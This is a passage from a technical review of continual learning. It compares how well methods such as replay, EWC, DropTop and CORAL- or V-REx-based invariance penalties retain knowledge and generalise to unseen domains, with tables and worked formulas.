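Kim and colleagues assume that networks respond most strongly to cues because they are easy to learn, so during training their method, DropTop, masks the parts of an image that produce the strongest responses. It raises or lowers the proportion masked, depending on which change reduces the loss on stored examples more. Across five replay methods and five test sets, DropTop raised average accuracy by 5.3% and reduced forgetting by 6.5%, both in relative terms. Masking random parts of the image worked less well.

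Higher accuracy did not always come with less forgetting. On photographs without their backgrounds, DropTop raised the accuracy of ordinary replay from 32.8% to 35.9%, but forgetting also rose from 45.0 to 47.8 points, an increase within the margin of error. DropTop does not require researchers to identify the cue in advance, but it could also mask useful features if the network responds to them most strongly.

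*Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (Shah et al., 2025) uses regression to remove the influence of confounding variables and updates the regression as the data change. It reports less forgetting where the confounders' effects change over time. *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* adds that relying on shortcuts in the stored replay examples makes forgetting worse.

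### Damage that appears later

A cue can also leave the useful features exposed to later training. In *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, Guo, Chen and Yu (2023) showed this by training a network on handwritten digits, one class at a time from 0 to 9. They added a faint four-pixel square to the corner of 90% of the training images of the digit 3, but not to the test images. To limit forgetting, they used OWM, which restricts how the weights can change.

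Immediately after training on the digit 3, the network recognised 92.9% of the test 3s, compared with 99.5% for a network trained without squares. By the end of the sequence, these figures had fallen to 51.9% and 89.3%. The square reduced accuracy by about 7 points at first and by 37 points after six more digits. Accuracy on the other digits was almost unaffected, and the same squares had little effect under joint training.

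Guo and colleagues suggest that the method protected the square as a feature of the digit 3 and protected the shape less. Training on later digits with similar shapes could then overwrite what the network had learned about the shape. In a version that used small adversarial changes to the images instead of squares, accuracy on the digit 3 fell during training on 5 and 8, which both resemble a 3. It fell from 88.6% to 50.6% during training on 5, and from 37.9% to 24.8% during training on 8.

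The clean test images act as a nearly unseen domain, because only 10% of the training 3s looked like them. Fᵤ, the drop from peak to final accuracy on such a domain, was 41 points with the squares and 10 points without them. If the explanation is right, accuracy on held-out 3s with the square would have fallen much less. A test on clean images just after training on the 3s would also have shown little sign of the later drop.

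The size of the effect varies. On small colour photographs, a replay method called DER++ ended with 80.8% accuracy on the affected class, compared with 85.2% without the altered pixels. A method that gives different tasks separate parameters showed no loss. Guo and colleagues also found that the digit network's accuracy fell substantially only when a high proportion of images were altered, which makes a rare scanner fault less worrying than a mark on nearly every slide.

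As a preliminary remedy, Guo and colleagues add a "rejection" class, which the network learns first from random noise. Final accuracy on the digit 3 was then 85.2% with the squares and 86.3% without them, so most of the damage disappeared. The noise set was four times as large as the digit training set, and they tested the remedy only with digits and OWM.

### How a sequence can expose a cue

Training on several domains in sequence also gives a learner evidence that it could not get from one. If a feature predicts the label well at one hospital and less well at the next, the learner can treat the change as a warning that the feature may be unreliable. Javed, White and Bengio (2020) base a method on this idea in *Learning Causal Models Online*. They call a feature f spurious if the expected label when it is present, E[y | f = 1], changes over time.

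The method trains a linear model on one example after another and tracks how much each weight varies. A stable feature's weight settles, while an unstable feature's keeps changing with the latest data. After a warm-up period, the method gradually switches off the features whose weights vary more than average.

Javed and colleagues tested it on the coloured digits from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, arranged as a stream in which the accuracy of the colour cue occasionally switched between 80% and 90%. In an ideal logistic model, a feature with accuracy p contributes log(p/(1 − p)). The digit's accuracy is always 75%, so its contribution stays at 1.10, while colour's switches between 1.39 and 2.20. Colour is therefore a stronger but less stable feature than the digit.

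The final test again reversed the colours.

| Method | Accuracy with the training colours (%) | Accuracy with reversed colours (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online training | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| Invariance penalty, latest example only | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| Invariance penalty, colour level known | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Removing features with unstable weights | 75.0 | 75.0 |

The method had no access to the colour level, yet it matched an invariance penalty that did. It also lost 10 points of accuracy on data like the training data, so a developer who compared only held-out accuracy would have rejected it.

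The order of the examples was essential. When Javed and colleagues stored 500,000 examples and drew from them at random, the variation in the weights could no longer be used to identify colour as spurious. This is a drawback of ordinary replay, but a developer could keep the information by recording each stored example's domain, since the successful invariance penalty also worked with shuffled data when it was given the colour level.

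Javed and colleagues had a network learn its own features from images in which colour predicted the label with an accuracy that varied between 76% and 99%. The network scored 68.8% with the training colours and 68.7% with the colours reversed. When they fixed colour's accuracy at 85%, it scored 84.0% with the training colours and 14.0% with them reversed. The method had no variation to detect in that case. To save time, they estimated the variation separately, using data grouped by colour level, so these results do not fully demonstrate learning from a stream.

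Hospital data would be a harder test because a sequence of four hospitals has only three changes of domain, whereas the first experiment had about 100 changes in the colour level over a million training steps. The type of change matters too. In the strict variant of ConCon, a blue object always indicates the positive class in task 1 but can appear in either class later, so it is unstable by Javed and colleagues' definition. In the disjoint variant, a blue object indicates the positive class whenever it appears, so it is stable by the same definition even though it is only a cue.

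*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) later confirmed that ordinary methods make poor use of this evidence. It found that existing approaches, including those for continual learning, failed to identify invariant features when domains arrived one after another. Its Bayesian method extends invariant risk minimisation to sequences of domains, and matched or outperformed earlier approaches on several datasets.

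Averaging a network's weights from different stages of training may be a simpler way to use the sequence. In *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025) trained a network on photographs and then on two more tasks with the same photographs. In the first of these tasks, half of the images had a coloured patch that indicated the class, and in the second, half had a patch of black and white noise. After each of these tasks, the network scored above 98.5% on images with that task's patch.

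When Hess and colleagues averaged the weights from the two stages, the network lost much of its reliance on the patches. Accuracy on photographs without patches rose to as much as 62.7%, compared with 61.3% before either task. The gain is small, and they regard the loss of task-specific knowledge mainly as a risk, because averaging could also remove something useful learned from only one task. When both tasks used the same coloured patches, the averaged network still relied on them.

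## What experiments show about the two measurements

ConCon shows that a network can retain almost everything it learned and still do no better than guessing on other data, but ConCon was designed to produce this failure. Janetzky and colleagues used more ordinary data. They report accuracy on the source domains, backward transfer and accuracy on an unseen domain for 18 sequential training methods on six datasets.

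### Eighteen methods on six datasets

Besides rotated digits and Camelyon17, the datasets include two sets of small, artificially corrupted photographs. In CIFAR10C, the network trains on clean photographs and then on six groups of corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog. The unseen domain has other corruptions, including pixelation and JPEG compression. TinyImageNetC is similar but has 200 classes. WM811K contains maps of faults on silicon wafers, grouped by production lot. In Covertype, a network predicts the type of forest from measurements such as elevation and slope. It trains on three wilderness areas in turn, and the fourth is the unseen domain.

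The methods are sequential fine-tuning, 12 existing continual learning methods and five new ones that combine replay with techniques for learning domain-invariant features. The table gives averages over the six datasets, ordered by performance on the unseen domains. The new methods appear under the names of the techniques they build on.

| Method | Source domains (%) | Backward transfer (points) | Unseen domains (%) |
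|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL-based (new) | 88.0 | 10.7 | 64.7 |
| VREX-based (new) | 89.1 | 8.4 | 63.4 |
| MMD-based (new) | 89.5 | 8.2 | 63.1 |
| ER-ACE | 91.4 | 9.5 | 62.8 |
| STAR | 90.9 | 10.6 | 62.1 |
| FDR | 89.7 | 7.9 | 61.2 |
| ANDMask-based (new) | 80.4 | 8.4 | 60.9 |
| Fishr-based (new) | 86.8 | 7.7 | 60.3 |
| EFC | 86.1 | 9.0 | 59.2 |
| AGEM | 85.6 | 7.6 | 58.5 |
| COPE | 69.9 | 6.6 | 56.2 |
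| LODE | 78.9 | 11.4 | 54.9 |
| SARL | 71.0 | 4.2 | 54.0 |
| SI | 82.2 | 7.9 | 52.9 |
| SNR | 79.4 | 10.9 | 52.8 |
| EWC | 83.3 | 11.5 | 52.0 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 82.7 | 11.3 | 50.4 |
| UPGD | 69.3 | 9.0 | 48.2 |

Replay produces the largest improvement in accuracy on both source and unseen domains. Janetzky and colleagues describe ER-ACE as essentially fine-tuning with replay. It scores 8.7 points higher than plain fine-tuning on the source domains and 12.4 points higher on the unseen ones. The CORAL-based method scores 1.9 points higher than ER-ACE on the unseen domains but 3.4 points lower on the source domains.

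### Backward transfer predicts less than accuracy

The three methods with the highest backward transfer are EWC, LODE and fine-tuning. All three score below the average of 57.6% on the unseen domains.

Janetzky and colleagues do not report correlations, but their averages are enough to calculate them. Across the 18 methods, performance on the unseen domains has a correlation of about −0.1 with backward transfer and about +0.7 with source-domain accuracy. The correlation with source-domain accuracy stays above 0.7 even without the three methods that learned the source domains worst (UPGD, COPE and SARL).

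Calculating the correlations within each dataset gives similar results. The correlation for backward transfer ranges from −0.57 on the wafer maps to +0.38 on TinyImageNetC, and is within 0.1 of zero on three of the six datasets. The correlation for source-domain accuracy is positive on all six, ranging from 0.59 on Covertype to 0.96 on the wafer maps and Camelyon17.

The correlation of +0.38 on TinyImageNetC depends on a single method, SARL. It scored 0.7% on both the source domains and the unseen domain, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes. Its backward transfer was only −0.8 points because it had learned almost nothing to forget, much like the invented method C. Without SARL, the correlation falls to 0.03.

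There was also very little forgetting. Of the 108 backward transfer values, one for each combination of method and dataset, only three are negative. Even plain fine-tuning improved on earlier domains by an average of 11.3 points. The training schedule may explain this. Each domain received a fixed number of training steps, between 500 and 2,500 depending on the dataset, so a network may not have finished learning one domain when the next arrived. Later domains then trained it further on the same classes.

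In these conditions, a method can get high backward transfer by learning each domain badly at first. UPGD had the highest backward transfer on the wafer maps (13.1 points) and the lowest score on the unseen production lots. The low correlation is therefore good evidence against choosing a method by backward transfer when accuracy is still rising, but much weaker evidence about networks that forget severely.

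The source-domain accuracy figures have a different weakness. Janetzky and colleagues measured accuracy on the training examples, because they had used their validation data to choose the settings and had set aside no other test data from the source domains. The figures may therefore include some memorisation, and held-out data might give a higher or lower correlation. The averages also combine accuracy on five datasets with macro F1, which gives every class equal weight, on the wafer maps.

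### Where source accuracy misleads

A correlation of 0.7 leaves room for large disagreements, and the largest are on Covertype.

| Method | Source areas (%) | Backward transfer (points) | Unseen area (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER-ACE | 81.5 | 18.2 | 37.7 |
| EWC | 64.6 | 21.8 | 8.0 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 64.3 | 11.8 | 8.1 |
| CORAL-based | 63.2 | 12.3 | 45.2 |

ER-ACE scores 18 points higher than the CORAL-based method on the source areas but 7.5 points lower on the unseen area. This reversal may be partly due to chance, because the CORAL-based method's average over three runs has a standard error of 3.9 points.

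The comparison with EWC is much clearer. EWC is slightly more accurate than the CORAL-based method on the source areas, and it has the highest backward transfer of all 18 methods. But its accuracy on the unseen area is the lowest, 37 points below the CORAL-based method's. This is worse than guessing among the six forest types, which would give about 17%, so EWC must have learned something that was misleading there. Its penalty probably didn't cause this, since fine-tuning did just as badly without one. These results come from one choice of unseen area, and the ranking of methods changed when Janetzky and colleagues held out a different one.

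On Camelyon17, the 0.96 correlation between accuracy at the source hospitals and accuracy at the fifth hospital comes mostly from LODE and SARL, which did badly at both. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.4. STAR and the CORAL-based method both scored 95.4% at the source hospitals, but at the fifth STAR scored 86.9% and the CORAL-based method 91.7%. However, STAR's result varied considerably between runs. EWC scored only 92.6% at the source hospitals but reached 90.7% at the fifth. A developer could use source-domain accuracy to rule out LODE and SARL, but it would help less in choosing among the 16 methods that worked.

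On rotated digits, the two measurements rank the methods in a similar order, but a small difference on the source rotations can accompany a much larger one on the unseen rotation. Fine-tuning scored 2.6 points below the CORAL-based method on the source rotations (96.5% against 99.1%) and 33.3 points below it on the unseen one (39.5% against 72.8%).

Janetzky and colleagues argue that nearly all methods start from similar performance on the source domains, so their own methods must do better elsewhere because they learn the underlying causal mechanisms. On Covertype, the CORAL-based method and fine-tuning have similar source-domain accuracy but very different results on the unseen area, which supports part of this argument but does not show that the features are causal. Ordinary replay also achieves much of the average advantage over fine-tuning, although it has no component for finding invariant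 features.

### When the domain gives away the class

The two measurements can disagree even more if each domain contains only some of the classes, as in the experiments of Yan and colleagues. The final network has to recognise every class in every domain. All the methods started from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs.

One of the benchmarks, Split DigitsDG, has five tasks with two digits each. The images come from four domains, including handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. The table compares accuracy on each task's training domain with accuracy on the same digits in the other domains.

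| Method | Task's own domain (%) | Other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 89.25 | 1.44 |
| S-Prompt | 45.72 | 0.36 |
| L2P | 44.14 | 31.44 |
| SLCA | 83.11 | 41.38 |

RanPAC classifies images using detailed statistics of the pretrained network's features. Its accuracy is 45 points higher than L2P's on the tasks' own domains but 30 points lower on the other domains, where it scores far below the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

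Yan and colleagues suggest that detailed feature statistics capture information about the domain that does not transfer. The benchmark's design suggests a more specific explanation, that the network may learn which digits appear in each domain. Suppose only the task with the digits 4 and 5 used house numbers. Every house number in training would then be a 4 or a 5, so the network could rule out the other eight digits whenever it recognised a house number. If the test included a 7 from a house number, and the network had learned 7s from handwriting, this rule would guarantee a wrong answer.

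The scores expected under this explanation are close to the reported ones. With five tasks and four domains, two tasks share a domain and the other three have one each. Suppose a classifier recognises the domain perfectly but cannot tell digits apart. It guesses between two digits in three of the tasks and among four in the other two, so it scores (3 × 50 + 2 × 25)/5, or 40%, on the tasks' own domains. On the other domains it scores 0%, because it always chooses a digit from the wrong task. S-Prompt's results are close to these. A classifier that could also tell the digits apart perfectly would score 100% on the tasks' own domains and 0% on the others, which is close to RanPAC's results. Yan and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

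The hospital sequence is safer in this respect because every hospital has images with and without tumours, so a network cannot determine whether an image shows a tumour from the hospital alone. Recognising the hospital can still help it predict the answer if tumours are more common at some hospitals, as pneumonia was in the chest X-rays.

The disagreement is much smaller on Split Office-Home, which contains everyday objects as art, clip art, product images and photographs. RanPAC scored 94% on the tasks' own domains and 71% on the others, while L2P scored 85% and 70%. The pretrained network probably already recognised many of these objects in several styles, which would make the domain less useful as a cue.

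Yan and colleagues also measured forgetting and tested the networks on a domain that no task had used. For this test they rebuilt the digits benchmark with three training domains and kept the fourth aside. HiDe-PreT, which trains separate parameters for each task, forgot only about 2 points, but scored 18% on the unseen domain. SLCA forgot 16 to 20 points and scored 45%, although that result varied widely between task sequences. (The paper's caption and column headings disagree about which domains each forgetting figure covers, but HiDe-PreT's figures are much lower either way.)

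HiDe-PreT's forgetting was low because it had less accuracy to lose. Its average accuracy over all tasks and training domains was only 26%, compared with 48% for SLCA. The same thing happened on Split CORe50, a dataset of objects filmed against different backgrounds and in different light. HiDe-PreT lost about 4 points to forgetting and scored 37% on the unseen domain, while SLCA lost about 7 points and scored 80%.

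### Evidence that retention helps transfer

*Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case that the two goals agree. Earlier studies had found that methods for reducing forgetting often also reduce forward transfer. Those studies measured transfer by accuracy on a new task after training on it, and Chen and colleagues object to this measure. A method such as EWC restricts that training to protect older tasks, so accuracy on the new task may be low even if the network's existing features would have been very useful.

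They therefore measure transfer before the network trains on the new task, in four steps:

1. Freeze the features that the network has learned so far.
2. Take a few labelled examples of each class in the next task, for instance five, ten or twenty.
3. Train a temporary linear classifier on the frozen features of these examples.
4. Test that classifier on the next task, discard it, and continue the ordinary training.

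This procedure is a form of linear probing, which tests how much useful information a simple classifier can extract from a network's features. Because the temporary classifier does not affect the network, a method's restrictions on training cannot directly lower the classifier's score.

Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuning, replay, AGEM and two methods that use all the earlier data. One trains on the old and new tasks together. The other, FOMAML, trains the network so that a few training steps on some examples from a task improve its performance on other examples from that task. The table gives the rank correlation between low forgetting and successful probing. Each range covers the results with five, ten and twenty examples per class.

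| Benchmark | Random starting weights | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 0.56 to 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.62 |
| CLEAR10 | 0.65 to 0.73 | 0.37 to 0.64 |
| CLEAR100 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| Split ImageNet | 0.79 to 0.85 | not tested |

All the correlations are positive, and 26 of the 33 are above 0.5. The pattern also held with a smaller network, and when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the few examples instead of training only a linear classifier. The two CLEAR benchmarks are closest to the hospital case, because their classes stay the same while the photographs come from successive years.

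When Chen and colleagues tested pretrained networks, one method, LP-FT, did not fit the pattern. LP-FT trains a new classifier on the existing features before it changes any other weights. On Split CIFAR-10, it forgot 3.4 points and FOMAML only 1.4, yet LP-FT's features transferred better. LP-FT had kept more of its accuracy on ImageNet, the pretraining data, and Chen and colleagues conclude that retention helps transfer if it includes what the network learned in pretraining. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it after seeing the exception. It also implies that forgetting measured only on the tasks in the sequence can be a poor guide to transfer in a pretrained network.

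The correlations do not prove that retention caused the better transfer. The two methods with the least forgetting usually had access to all the earlier data, so they trained on a wider variety of images at every stage. Chen and colleagues' results with different amounts of replay are ambiguous for the same reason, because storing more examples usually reduced forgetting and improved transfer but also gave the network more varied data.

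Successful probing also differs from out-of-domain accuracy because the probe is trained on labelled examples from the new task. In the earlier example with shape and colour, a network that relied on colour scored 50% in a new domain. If its features also encode shape, a probe trained on enough labelled images from that domain would learn to ignore colour, and its accuracy could approach the 85% that shape allows. Chen and colleagues' finding is therefore more relevant if the fifth hospital can label some images and retrain the last layer than if it has to use the network as it is.

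Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how the tasks are related. If what a network learned from earlier tasks were misleading in the next one, remembering it would make transfer worse. They consider such tasks very rare in practice, but a cue that reverses its meaning in a new domain has this effect, and EWC's result on Covertype suggests that it can happen in real data without anyone arranging it.

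### Forgotten features

Other researchers have questioned whether forgetting affects a network's features much. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) measures forgetting in the features by training a new linear probe on an old task's data before and after the network learns another task. The probe's accuracy often falls much less than the network's own accuracy. Zhang and colleagues went further in 2022 and concluded that representation learning and catastrophic forgetting were largely separate problems. If they were right, a developer who cared only about new hospitals could ignore forgetting.

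Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, disagree. They point out that a probe may do fairly well on a task before the network has trained on it, because earlier tasks have already taught the network useful features. They therefore divide the loss by the amount gained during training on the task:

relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

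Suppose a probe's accuracy on a task rises from 70% to 85% while the network trains on it, and later falls to 72%. The drop is only 13 points, but it is 87% of the gain. In experiments with 19 tasks of five image classes each, fine-tuned networks lost nearly all the probe accuracy they had gained on each task, except for the first few tasks. As a share of the gain, forgetting was about as great in the features as in the network's outputs.

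The first tasks seemed to be an exception because the network kept learning the same general features from later tasks. Hess and colleagues checked this by training further networks that skipped one task. Just after the sixth task, a probe for that task scored 13 points higher on a network that had trained on it than on one that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, the difference was only 1 point, so nearly all the information about the sixth task that remained in the network could also have come from the other tasks.

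Hess and colleagues then tested whether this loss matters for a task the network never trains on. They saved a copy of a fine-tuned network after each of the 19 tasks and trained a probe on the features of all the copies together. This ensemble learned in the same way as the fine-tuned network but could not forget, so comparing the two is a better test of cause and effect than comparing different training methods. The table shows how much each method improved the probe's accuracy on a twentieth task, compared with random weights.

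| Method | Probe accuracy just after each task (%) | Improvement on the task left out (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of saved copies | 86.4 | 36.5 |
| LwF | 85.2 | 32.1 |
| MAS | 79.2 | 25.9 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Replay | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| PackNet | 79.2 | 19.5 |

The ensemble improved by 11.6 points more than fine-tuning. It also gave the probe many more features, but Hess and colleagues reached the same conclusion after reducing the number of features. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that forgetting harms transfer.

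The other methods complicate that view. Replay and MAS, which penalises changes to important weights, both forgot less than fine-tuning but transferred only about as well. Hess and colleagues suggest that this is because both methods learned each task less well initially. Replay transferred better when it stored more examples. PackNet reserves separate weights for each task and forgets nothing, but it transferred worst, probably because the features for one task were of little use for another. LwF, which keeps the network's outputs close to those of its earlier version, did best among the practical methods.

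Retention can therefore help a network on new data if it does not prevent the network from learning or combining what it learns. Neither the ensemble nor PackNet forgets anything, so a forgetting score alone cannot be used to distinguish them.

*Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning* (2022) shows how useful features can decay. The researchers trained a small network on artificial tasks whose true features they knew. One feature was relevant only in every second task. The network's version of it moved closer to the true feature during tasks that used it and away during tasks that did not. After many tasks, its similarity to the true feature stopped improving at about 0.8. In the same way, a tissue feature that matters at the fifth hospital could deteriorate while the tumour network trains on data from the fourth, if that feature is rarely needed there.

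But a network can improve on new data while losing performance on old data. *The Empirical Impact of Forgetting and Transfer in Continual Visual Odometry* (2024) trained a network to estimate a camera's movement from its images, in one environment after another. Training in earlier environments helped the network with new ones throughout the experiment, even though backward transfer was always negative and forgetting increased.

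### Retained in training conditions, lost elsewhere

A robot experiment shows the opposite pattern. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) studied Pi0, a pretrained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They trained it on four sets of simulated tasks, one task at a time. They used replay, drawing half of each training batch from a memory of 1,000 frames per task.

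After training the model on each task, Ruiz and colleagues tested it on all the tasks so far, both in their original form and in seven altered versions that did not appear in training. One version added sensor noise, and the others changed the background textures, the robot's starting position, the camera angle, the layout of the objects, the lighting or the wording of the instructions. The table shows the average fall in success rate after the model first learned a task, so a negative value means that the success rate rose.

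| Set of tasks | Original conditions (points) | Altered conditions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.6 | 40 |
| Object | −0.5 | 48 |
| Goal | −1.7 | 42 |
| LIBERO-10 | −3.6 | 16 |

The model forgot almost nothing under the original conditions, but under the altered ones its success rate often fell to about zero after only one or two more tasks. The smaller fall on LIBERO-10, one of the two hardest sets, may only mean that the success rate there was lower to begin with.

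Just after learning a task, the model did somewhat worse under altered conditions, but it could still do many of the tasks. Later training destroyed that ability, so these losses differ from a failure to generalise in the first place. Fᵤ measures this kind of loss as the fall from peak to final accuracy on an unseen domain, but backward transfer on the original tasks did not reveal it. Replay may have hidden the problem, because the stored frames came only from the original conditions and so gave the model practice only in the conditions of the standard test.

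On the two simpler sets, Spatial and Object, success under the different alterations rose and fell at the same tasks and stages of training. A change of lighting and a change of camera angle have little in common as images, so Ruiz and colleagues suspect a shared cause inside the model. The features from its image encoder stayed fairly stable, while the later parts, which combine images with instructions and choose the movements, changed more.

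Ruiz and colleagues also used linear probes to predict the position of the object the robot had to move. A probe trained on features from the original conditions failed badly under altered ones, and often did worse than always predicting the average position. A new probe trained on features from the altered conditions recovered much of the lost accuracy. The model's features still contained information about the object's position, but in a form that the first probe could not use.

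This result helps to reconcile the robot experiment with Chen and colleagues' findings. Their probes learn from labelled examples of the new task, so they can use information even if its form has changed. The robot had no such examples and had to rely on its existing controller. Newly trained probes could therefore find plenty of useful information in a model that fails at nearly every altered task. The evidence comes from one model in simulation, and Ruiz and colleagues did not show that repairing the mismatch would restore the robot's performance.

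## Training methods that aim at both

Replay kept the robot's skills only in the conditions its memory covered. To do well in other conditions too, a network has to rely on features that work the same way across domains. Domain generalisation researchers encourage this with invariance penalties, but they designed these penalties for joint training, and applying them is difficult when domains arrive one at a time.

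### What an invariance penalty does

Under joint training, every update can use examples from all the source domains. An invariance penalty measures how much some quantity differs between the domains, and training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty. Janetzky and colleagues build on five such techniques, including V-REx and CORAL.

V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares the domains' average losses, or risks. If rⱼ is the risk on domain j and r̄ is the mean risk over s domains, the penalty is the variance of the risks:

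P = (1/s) Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)², for j = 1, …, s

In the coloured digits from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, colour predicts the label with 80% accuracy in one source domain and 90% in the other, while shape predicts it with 75% accuracy in both. If we simplify by using the error rate as the risk, a network that uses colour has risks of 0.20 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025. A network that uses shape has a risk of 0.25 in both domains, so the variance is zero. The total loss, which is the mean plus λ times the variance, is 0.15 + 0.0025λ for colour and 0.25 for shape, so shape has the lower loss only if λ is above 40. Janetzky and colleagues searched for λ between 0.1 and 100,000.

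CORAL compares the network's internal features instead. In the form that Janetzky and colleagues use, μⱼ is the mean feature vector on domain j, Cⱼ is the covariance matrix of the features, and μ̄ and C̄ are the averages over domains:

P = (1/s) Σⱼ (‖μⱼ − μ̄‖² + ‖Cⱼ − C̄‖²), for j = 1, …, s

The second norm sums the squared differences between corresponding matrix entries. If one hospital's stain makes all its slides darker, any feature that measures darkness will have a different mean there, so CORAL discourages the network from encoding darkness.

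CORAL doesn't use the labels, so it can fail to penalise a cue that V-REx would penalise. In the coloured digits, both colours are about equally common in each domain. A network that encoded only colour would therefore have nearly the same feature statistics in both domains, and CORAL's penalty would be close to zero.

Both penalties can also work against useful features. If one hospital's images are blurrier, even the right features will give a higher loss there, and V-REx will penalise the difference. CORAL can penalise useful features when classes are more common in some domains than in others. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the other, so even a perfect pneumonia detector would have a very different mean output at each. Janetzky and colleagues avoided this problem on Covertype by using equal numbers of each forest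 type within each area.

Neither penalty helps against a tint that accompanies tumours in the same way at all four source hospitals, because the tint creates no difference between hospitals to penalise.

### Why the penalty fails in sequence

If an update contains examples from only one domain, r̄ equals r₁ and the V-REx penalty is zero. The CORAL penalty is also zero, so adding either penalty to sequential fine-tuning on one domain at a time does not change the training.

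An obvious remedy is to save a summary of each domain before moving on. Janetzky and colleagues call this the naive approach. For V-REx, the summary is a single number, the average loss ρⱼ on domain j at the end of training on it. When the network trains on domain s, the penalty becomes

P = (1/(s − 1)) Σⱼ (rₛ − ρⱼ)², for j = 1, …, s − 1

This looks like the original formula, but only rₛ depends on the current weights. Writing ρ̄ for the mean of the saved losses, the gradient of the total loss is

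[1 + 2λ(rₛ − ρ̄)] ∇rₛ

The bracket is a single number, so the penalty can lengthen, shorten or reverse the usual step. With λ = 10 and ρ̄ = 0.3, the bracket is negative whenever the current loss is below 0.25, and training then makes the network worse on the current domain.

Under joint training with two domains, the gradient of the penalty is ½(r₁ − r₂)(∇r₁ − ∇r₂). Weight changes that would help both domains equally cancel out, leaving those that would help one domain more than the other. This difference between the two gradients identifies a domain-specific feature, and a saved average loss contains no information about it.

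The naive version of CORAL is less limited because it compares current features with saved means and covariances, which changes the direction of the step. But these saved statistics describe the features of an earlier network, and images from the first hospital would produce different features as the weights change.

The naive versions of V-REx, CORAL and two other techniques scored only 0.9 to 3.3 points higher than fine-tuning on the unseen domains, averaged over the six datasets, with CORAL gaining the most. The fifth, ANDMask, scored 19.0%, compared with 50.4% for fine-tuning. ANDMask changes a weight only if the domains' gradients agree on the direction. Its naive version saves gradients for the earlier domains and averages them into every new step. The network is therefore repeatedly updated with gradients that were valid only for its old weights, which probably explains why ANDMask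 scored no better than guessing on Camelyon17.

### Replay with a penalty

The full methods of Janetzky and colleagues store examples, so that each update again includes several domains. Training on domain s works as follows:

1. Take a batch from the current domain and a batch from each earlier domain. The earlier examples come from a memory of 1,000 or 5,000 examples, depending on the dataset, with a separate part for each domain.
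2. Calculate the ordinary classification loss on all these examples together.
3. Calculate the chosen statistic for each domain's batch with the current weights, and penalise differences between the domains. For CORAL, the statistic consists of the feature means and covariances.
4. For each earlier domain, penalise the distance between the statistic on its replayed examples and the value saved when training on that domain ended.
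5. At the end of training on domain s, save its statistic for later use.

The combined objective is

L(θ) = L_replay(θ) + λ P(θ) + β A(θ)

where L_replay is the loss from step 2, P the invariance penalty from step 3, and A the alignment term from step 4. For CORAL, with saved values μⱼ* and Cⱼ*,

A = Σⱼ (‖μⱼ − μⱼ*‖² + ‖Cⱼ − Cⱼ*‖²), for j = 1, …, s − 1

The V-REx version aligns the network's outputs on stored examples instead of their average loss, which makes this term a form of distillation.

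The naive approach pulls the second hospital's features towards the first hospital's saved statistics. Alignment instead pulls the features of the first hospital's replayed images towards those statistics, so that a small memory continues to represent that hospital as the network changes.

The last two terms of the objective can conflict. If two earlier hospitals had different feature means when training on them ended, the penalty draws these means together while alignment holds them apart. The penalty also doesn't apply during training on the first domain, because there is no other domain to compare it with. If the network learns to rely on a tint there, alignment could help preserve that reliance, much as EWC can preserve a cue.

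### What each part contributes

Janetzky and colleagues tested the alignment term by setting β to zero on rotated digits and Covertype. The table gives average accuracy on the two unseen domains.

| Technique | Without alignment (%) | With alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 49.7 | 55.5 |
| CORAL | 53.5 | 59.0 |
| ANDMask | 52.5 | 57.6 |
| MMD | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| Fishr | 56.1 | 47.8 |

Alignment improved four methods on average but lowered the accuracy of the Fishr-based one from 74.7% to 68.6% on digits and from 37.5% to 27.0% on Covertype. Fishr penalises differences between domains in how much their gradients vary. Janetzky and colleagues conclude that alignment generally helps, which is fair for the other four methods.

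They did not test alignment without the invariance penalty. They argue that removing the penalty would leave no statistics to align, so the method would become ordinary replay, which they represent with ER-ACE. However, λ and β are separate weights, and one could still calculate the statistics for alignment with λ set to zero. For V-REx, this would amount to replay with distillation, a common continual learning method.

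In the table, ER-ACE averaged 52.6% on the same two datasets, while the five methods with a penalty but no alignment averaged 52.8%. Without alignment, the penalty therefore added almost nothing to replay, except perhaps with Fishr. Part of the benefit that the paper attributes to invariance may come from distillation, or from the combination of the two. The comparison is imprecise because ER-ACE also differs from the simplest form of replay, and some results varied by several points between runs.

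Replay alone accounts for most of the improvement across the six datasets. ER-ACE scored 62.8% on the unseen domains, compared with 64.7% for the CORAL-based method, and achieved about 87% of that method's gain over fine-tuning. The CORAL-based method's advantage came mainly from Covertype and rotated digits, but ER-ACE scored 4 points higher on TinyImageNetC.

The new methods' advantage over replay stayed about the same with less memory. On three datasets, the best new method beat the best replay baseline by 3.8 points with the full memory, 3.7 with half and 3.6 with a quarter. The comparison slightly favours the new methods, because it compares the best of five new methods with the best of three replay baselines.

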